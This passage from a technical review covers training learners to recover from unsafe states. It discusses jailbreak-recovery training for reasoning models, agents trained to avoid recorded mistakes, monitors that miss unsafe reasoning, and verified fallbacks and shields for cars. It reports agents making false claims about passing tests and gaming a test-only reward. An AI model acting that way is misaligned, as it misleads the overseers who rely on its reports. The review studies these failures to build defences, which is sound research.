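All the models were less likely to return to safe reasoning from the later point, but training on their own mistakes helped at both points. The test places a model in an unsafe state and records whether it gets out, which the cruise-control study did not do.

The RECAP column comes from Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of the method, which used a yes-or-no reward and different data from the original. On WildJailbreak, this version beat plain RL by 4 and 5 points on the first two models and was 3 points worse on the third. Peng and colleagues had found a gain of 16 points on the same DeepSeek-Llama model. Zhang and colleagues had a much stronger baseline, because their plain RL training made six passes over data that included requests from the WildJailbreak collection.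 The benefit of ready-made flawed starts evidently depends on how good the ordinary training is.

Other researchers have applied the idea to agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. *ReTerm* (2026) restores the state that a failed attempt left behind and trains the agent to imitate a stronger model's recovery from it. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead restarts the agent just before a recorded mistake, so it practises avoiding the mistake rather than repairing it. The agent earns a reward only if its work passes the task's tests and a judge finds that its next five steps avoid the mistake. In an ablation, restarting the agent there raised a benchmark score by 7.9 points, and adding the judge's verdict raised it by another 6.5.

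Tian and colleagues also checked whether the agent had merely learned to score well with the judge used in training. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of attempts as measured by that judge, and from 29.8% to 11.7% as measured by a second judge that had no part in the reward. This supports a real improvement, although the researchers trained only one model, once per method. A comparison agent rewarded only for passing tests solved more tasks than before training, but it also printed unreadable binary files to the screen about five times as often.

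### How far the comparison with a car goes

The training has the same basic structure as recovery in physical control. The learner is placed in a bad state, like a car after a sudden disturbance, and its reward depends on getting out.

Recovery is easier for a language model than for a car in one respect. The model can still refuse at any point before it gives its answer, so it can recover from any flawed start, whereas a car that is too close to the car ahead may have no safe action left. Agents are more like the car, since they cannot take back a message they have already sent.

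The comparison with the two-car model fails for the region the learner should return to. A safety theorem defines that region for the two cars, but nobody has proved a similar theorem for reasoning, and text that a judge accepts can turn unsafe in the next sentence.

Unlike the braking margin, the reward doesn't measure a physical distance. We can't tell from a safety score of −3 how much more reasoning the model needs before it returns to a safe state, or how much harm its answer would do.

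The judge can also be wrong about whether reasoning is unsafe, whereas a ModelPlex monitor evaluates its condition exactly, even when the model behind the condition is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues compared their monitoring model with GPT-4o on 2,935 pieces of reasoning. When the monitoring model raised an alarm, GPT-4o agreed 94% of the time, but the monitoring model missed 904 of the pieces GPT-4o considered unsafe, or about 35%. The agreement was high partly because nearly nine in ten pieces were unsafe. The monitoring model flagged about 30% of the few safe ones.

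Designers can avoid a learned judge for some tasks. *RIPPLE* (2026) trains coding agents to recover from errors and takes the task reward only from a check that runs the code. No program can check in this way whether an answer to a user's question is harmful.

A learned monitor can also be used while the model is running, instead of as a training reward. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) score a model's reasoning as it develops and insert a short reminder to think safely when the score falls below a threshold. On one set of harmful requests, this reduced one model's rate of harmful responses from 63% to 6%. Intervening during the first three reasoning steps was usually enough. The reminders don't train the model, so the protection lasts only while the monitor is running.

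## Proving safety when the model is wrong: bounded errors and several models

A recovery reward can make a return to safety more likely, but it can't guarantee that the system will return in time. In 2019, Platzer asked what could guarantee this and answered that it depends on how wrong the model is. If every assumption is false, only "magic" would help. Engineers can still prove safety if they know how large the error can get, or if they have a list of models that includes the right one. They can also leave some of the model's parameters open and measure them during operation.

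### Fallback control

When a ModelPlex monitor returns false, a fallback takes over that may choose only actions the verified model allows. For the car at the stop line, that means full braking. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves two theorems about when this keeps a system safe. Both use the loop invariant J, which for this car means having enough room to stop.

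One theorem covers bad decisions. The car is in state ω, where J holds, and the learner proposes an action that the controller monitor rejects. Before the car carries it out, the fallback β substitutes a permitted command, which gives the state μ̃. The car then moves to ν according to the model's equations x′ = f(x, u), where u is the command. The theorem states that J still holds:

$$\omega\in[\![J]\!],\;\;(\omega,\tilde\mu)\in[\![\beta]\!],\;\;(\tilde\mu,\nu)\in[\![x'=f(x,u)]\!]\;\Rightarrow\;\nu\in[\![J]\!]$$

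This works because a computer can discard a command it has not yet sent to the brakes. The theorem still holds only if the motion follows the equations, so it doesn't help on a wet road.

The other theorem, "model violation recoverability", covers violations of the physical model, but it guarantees less than its name suggests. It uses the same formula, with ω replaced by the last state before the violation. It shows only that the car would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over in that state and the physics had then followed the model. But by the time the monitor detects the violation, the car is already in the next state, where J may be false. Engineers therefore have to allow for such errors in advance to protect the car from them.

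### Adding the error to the model

Suppose engineers know that the car's real acceleration or braking always lies within Δ = 1 m/s² of the command. They can put this uncertainty into the model and prove that J survives every error of that size. The model monitor then asks whether some actual effect ũ, close enough to a permitted command u, explains the observed motion. If so, the car is still safe:

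$$\omega\in[\![J]\!]\;\wedge\;\exists\tilde u\,\bigl(|\tilde u-u|\le\Delta\;\wedge\;(\omega,\nu)\in[\![x'=f(x,\tilde u)]\!]\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;\nu\in[\![J]\!]$$

The original monitor raises an alarm on the wet road, where the car commands 5 m/s² of braking but gets 4. The new monitor accepts this motion because the error is within the bound.

In return, the car must always keep a larger gap, even on dry roads. The table shows the gap it needs when its speedometer reads 10 m/s. The last column applies if the car accelerates for half a second, at a commanded 2 m/s², before it can brake.

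| Errors allowed for | To brake now | To accelerate first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 17.4 m |
| Acceleration and braking off by up to 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | 21.9 m |
| Also speed reading off by 0.2 m/s and gap reading by 0.5 m | 13.5 m | 23.1 m |

In the second row, the car might brake at only 4 m/s², as on the wet road. If it accelerates first, it might gain speed at 3 m/s² instead of 2, which increases both the distance it travels while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. In the third row, the true speed could be 10.2 m/s and the true gap half a metre shorter than the reading.

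The wet-road car with a 12 m gap had a margin of +2 m under the original model but has a margin of −0.5 m under the new one, so the verified controller would have started braking earlier. ModelPlex can also produce a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether every outcome within the error bound would leave the car with enough room. If not, the monitor calls the fallback while braking is still sufficient.

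### Uncertain sensors

Sensor errors are harder to handle because the monitor never observes the true state. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each reading lies within Δ of the true value, which excludes faulty sensors. The controller must ensure that J holds for every true value compatible with the reading, and preserve this property from one reading to the next. The monitor then checks whether the model allows a transition from some value within Δ of the previous reading to some value within Δ of the current one. If it does, J still holds.

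The controller can't meet this requirement for the stop-line car. Suppose the car is standing at the line, Δ is 0.5 m and the sensor reads a gap of 0.5 m. The true gap could be anything from 0 to 1 m, and J holds throughout that range. The next reading could be −0.5 m, which is compatible with a car a metre past the line. The requirement then fails even though the car hasn't moved. If the car can't reverse, braking earlier doesn't solve this, because the same thing can happen wherever it stops.

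Mitsch and Platzer's second version solves the problem by remembering earlier readings. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for the true value and updates both with each reading. Once a reading shows that the standing car is not past the line, a later reading can't change that conclusion. The memory also lets the monitor detect slow drift, whereas a monitor that compares only consecutive readings can accept a total error of up to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps, which is 11 m after ten steps in this example.

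The researchers tested the monitors on simulated systems with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, a train monitor still never accepted a step it should have rejected, but about 6% of the steps a water-tank monitor accepted did not fit the model. These figures measure how well the monitors detect deviations, not how often a fallback then prevented an accident.

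All of these guarantees depend on correct error bounds. Platzer considers justifying such bounds for sensors the main remaining challenge, because a proof about control can't show how large a camera's errors might be.

### Several candidate models

A single wide error bound makes a car cautious forever, even if the road turns out to be dry. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* instead starts with several verified models and discards those that the data contradict. At each step, the learner proceeds as follows:

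1. It removes every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. It keeps only the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
3. It chooses one of these actions and learns from the result.

Suppose the stop-line car has three models, which assume braking of 5, 4 and 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, they require gaps of 10, 12.5 and 16.7 m, so the car must keep at least 16.7 m. If it has 20 m left on a wet road, where its true braking is 4 m/s², and brakes for half a second, the models predict speeds of 7.5, 8 and 8.5 m/s. The car measures 8 m/s, so only the correct model remains. The car has 15.5 m left and may accelerate for half a second, because it would then need 10.1 m to stop and have 11.3 m. The 3 m/s² model would have ruled this out, since it requires 13.5 m at the new speed.

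The safety theorem states that every state the learner reaches is safe if one model in the initial set is accurate, in the same sense as in the theorem for JSC. The accurate model never fails its own monitor, so it stays in the set and the learner never takes an action forbidden under it. The theorem also requires that the car start with enough room under that model, and that every state have at least one action allowed under all remaining models.

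The car would have learned nothing about its brakes by coasting, since all three models predict the same motion. The active version of the algorithm therefore looks for actions on which the models disagree, and chooses one of them with a fixed probability. Fulton and Platzer prove that the algorithm eventually rules out a wrong model with probability 1 if every state has a safe action that would show the model is wrong. The stop-line car doesn't meet this condition, because it can't test its brakes while standing still. It remains safe, but it may stay more cautious than necessary.

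The paper introduces verification-preserving model updates, which change a model's equations and adapt its controller and safety proof to match, so engineers don't have to write every model from scratch. One update adds a disturbance to the motion, and another makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle. A third uses data about earlier runs to construct linear equations, with a controller and a proof.

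### Tests with the right model on the list

In the cruise-control comparison with JSC, the new method avoided crashes and collected much more reward during training. Restricting actions to those that are safe under all models therefore did not make this learner perform worse than JSC, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of fewer crashes.

In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection and then pass a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The learner restored the full set of models when it moved from one subtask to the next, because a model that was wrong at the intersection may be right at the crosswalk. The paper reports the test as a success but gives no crash counts.

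Both tests were designed to satisfy the theorem's main assumption. If no model on the list is right, the car may crash before the data rule them all out. If the data do rule them all out, the published algorithm allows every action, because it has no models left to check actions against. The learner then has the same freedom as under JSC after a failed test.

The method can also discard the right model. Monitors that require exact readings may reject it because of sensor noise, and the method does not restore a wet-road model it removed on a dry road if rain starts during the same task.

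### Measuring the unknown during operation

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* replaces the list of models with one model that contains unknown numbers. In one example, the actual acceleration a depends on the commanded acceleration u through

$$a=\theta u+\varphi$$

Here θ describes how strongly the vehicle responds and φ is a constant push, for instance from a slope. The shield doesn't know either number, but it has a lower limit for θ and an upper limit for φ. The guaranteed braking is then

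$$b=\theta_{\text{low}}\,B-\varphi_{\text{high}}$$

and the vehicle needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. For the car with B = 5 m/s², limits of 0.7 and 0.5 m/s² guarantee braking of 3 m/s², or a stop within 16.7 m from 10 m/s. If measurements later tighten the limits to 0.9 and 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the distance falls to 11.4 m. The engineers prove safety once for all values of the limits, so the shield only has to insert new numbers at runtime.

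The measurements contain noise, so every new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure they will accept, and each update uses part of it. Suppose the noise in a measurement of φ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². To have at most a one-in-a-million chance of setting the upper limit too low, the shield must add 0.95 m/s² to a single reading. If it averages 25 independent readings, it needs to add only 0.19 m/s². Once the budget runs out, the shield keeps using the current limits.

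The learner may decide when to use the budget and how to weight the readings, but it must do so without access to their values. Otherwise it could pick the readings that happened to allow faster driving. For the same reason, the shield doesn't reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

Some unknowns change as the vehicle moves, such as the slope under a train on a hilly track. Readings from further back are less informative about the current slope. If the slope's effect changes by at most 0.002 m/s² per metre, a reading taken 100 m back needs an extra allowance of 0.2 m/s². The learner must then trade off using a few recent readings against averaging many older ones.

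The main theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget. It requires the real system to match the model for some value of the unknowns, and the noise to follow the stated distribution.

### Results of adaptive shielding

The experiments compared an adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield. The fixed shield kept its initial limits, but its learner received the same measurements as the other learners. The figures are averages over three training runs. Both shields had no crashes during training and testing in every setting.

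| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Trains on changing tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Trains on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

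The adaptive shield regained most of the reward that the fixed shield lost, except on the single hilly track, where it regained about half. The difference was clearest for the robot, which never crossed the river with a fixed shield because it could never locate the bridge with enough certainty. With an adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

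In the aircraft task, the intruder may or may not follow the rules for avoiding a collision. The shield must treat the intruder as noncompliant until two independent tests indicate otherwise. Each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting that the intruder complies, which is above the allowed error probability of 1 in 10 million. The probability that both tests are wrong is 1 in 100 million, which is within the limit.

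On the smoother tracks, raising the safety budget to 10% per episode increased the reward from 9.1 to 10.2 but led to an average of 124 crashes during training. This is consistent with the theorem, since a 10% budget permits 400 crashes in 4,000 episodes and training lasted at least that long. There were no crashes with a budget of 0.001% or less.

These tests, too, stayed within the shields' assumptions. The shield checks the learner's actions but has no model monitor to test whether the vehicle still follows the assumed equation. If the brakes fade as they heat up, for example, θ is no longer constant. An old limit could then be too optimistic, and the shield would not detect it.

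### What engineers must know in advance

| Method | Required in advance | If the real error was not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback with bounded error | largest sensor and actuator errors, a fallback safe under all of them | an alarm may come too late for the fallback |
| Several models | a list that includes an accurate model, a proof for each | a wrong model may stay in force, or none may remain |
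| Adaptive shield | the form of the equations, initial limits, the noise distribution | the limits may be wrong without an alarm |
| Recovery reward | a useful graded monitor, practice in off-model states | the learner still receives a score but has no guarantee |

Writing the proofs takes expertise, although less than the table may suggest. The four case studies for adaptive shielding produced 32 statements to prove, and the prover proved 27 of them with little or no help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Deciding which errors to include is harder, because a proof can't show that the engineers left out a source of error such as ice.

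A recovery reward can work without a bound on the error or a list of possible causes, provided the learner has practised under similar conditions and an available action still helps. A guarantee depends on knowing the possible errors in advance, so the reward is most useful when they are not known.

### Ice on the road

Suppose the engineers allowed for braking between 4 and 6 m/s², and the car meets ice that reduces it to 3. At 10 m/s and 12.5 m from the line, the verified controller brakes fully, as it should. Half a second later the car is moving at 8.5 m/s with 7.9 m left. Any braking within the assumed range would have slowed it more, so the monitor raises an alarm and calls the fallback. But the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it will still cross the line at 5 m/s.

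The car also has the emergency brake that the verified model leaves out. If ice weakens it by the same proportion, from 8 to 4.8 m/s², the car can still stop about 0.3 m before the line. A learner could discover this from the braking margin, even if the margin still assumes braking of 4 m/s²:

| Action for the next half-second | Speed | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 8.5 m/s | 3.6 m | −5.4 m |
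| Ordinary brake | 7.0 m/s | 4.0 m | −2.1 m |
| Emergency brake | 6.1 m/s | 4.2 m | −0.4 m |

The margin's size is wrong, because it suggests that even the emergency brake can't save the car, but the margin still ranks the actions correctly because it uses the speed and gap that each one actually produced. A recovery reward can therefore provide a correct ranking even after the guarantee has lapsed.

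### A reward behind a verified fallback

A designer could therefore give the learned recovery policy control only when the observed error exceeds the bound. For smaller errors, the verified restrictions and the fallback would still apply. JSC, by contrast, drops its restrictions after any mismatch.

The recovery policy would return control once the motion fits the error-tolerant model again and the car has the larger gap this model requires.

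False alarms would carry a new risk, because a broken sensor could make the error appear too large and hand control to an unproven policy while full braking was still safe. For the stop-line car, the designer could reduce this risk by allowing the policy to brake harder than the fallback but never more gently. That rule wouldn't suit a car on a motorway, where braking as hard as possible can cause a collision from behind.

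The policy would also need separate training without the shield. Like Recovery RL, the adaptive-shielding experiments stored the learner's rejected proposals instead of the fallback's actions, so a policy can't learn recovery from their data. The designer would have to simulate errors outside the verified bounds, such as weak brakes or sudden shifts, let the learner choose its own actions, and reward it for regaining the larger gap.

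Platzer recommends keeping the monitors active after deployment, even if their output guided training, because engineers can rarely prove that a learning program is correct. The monitors would then also determine when the learned policy may act.
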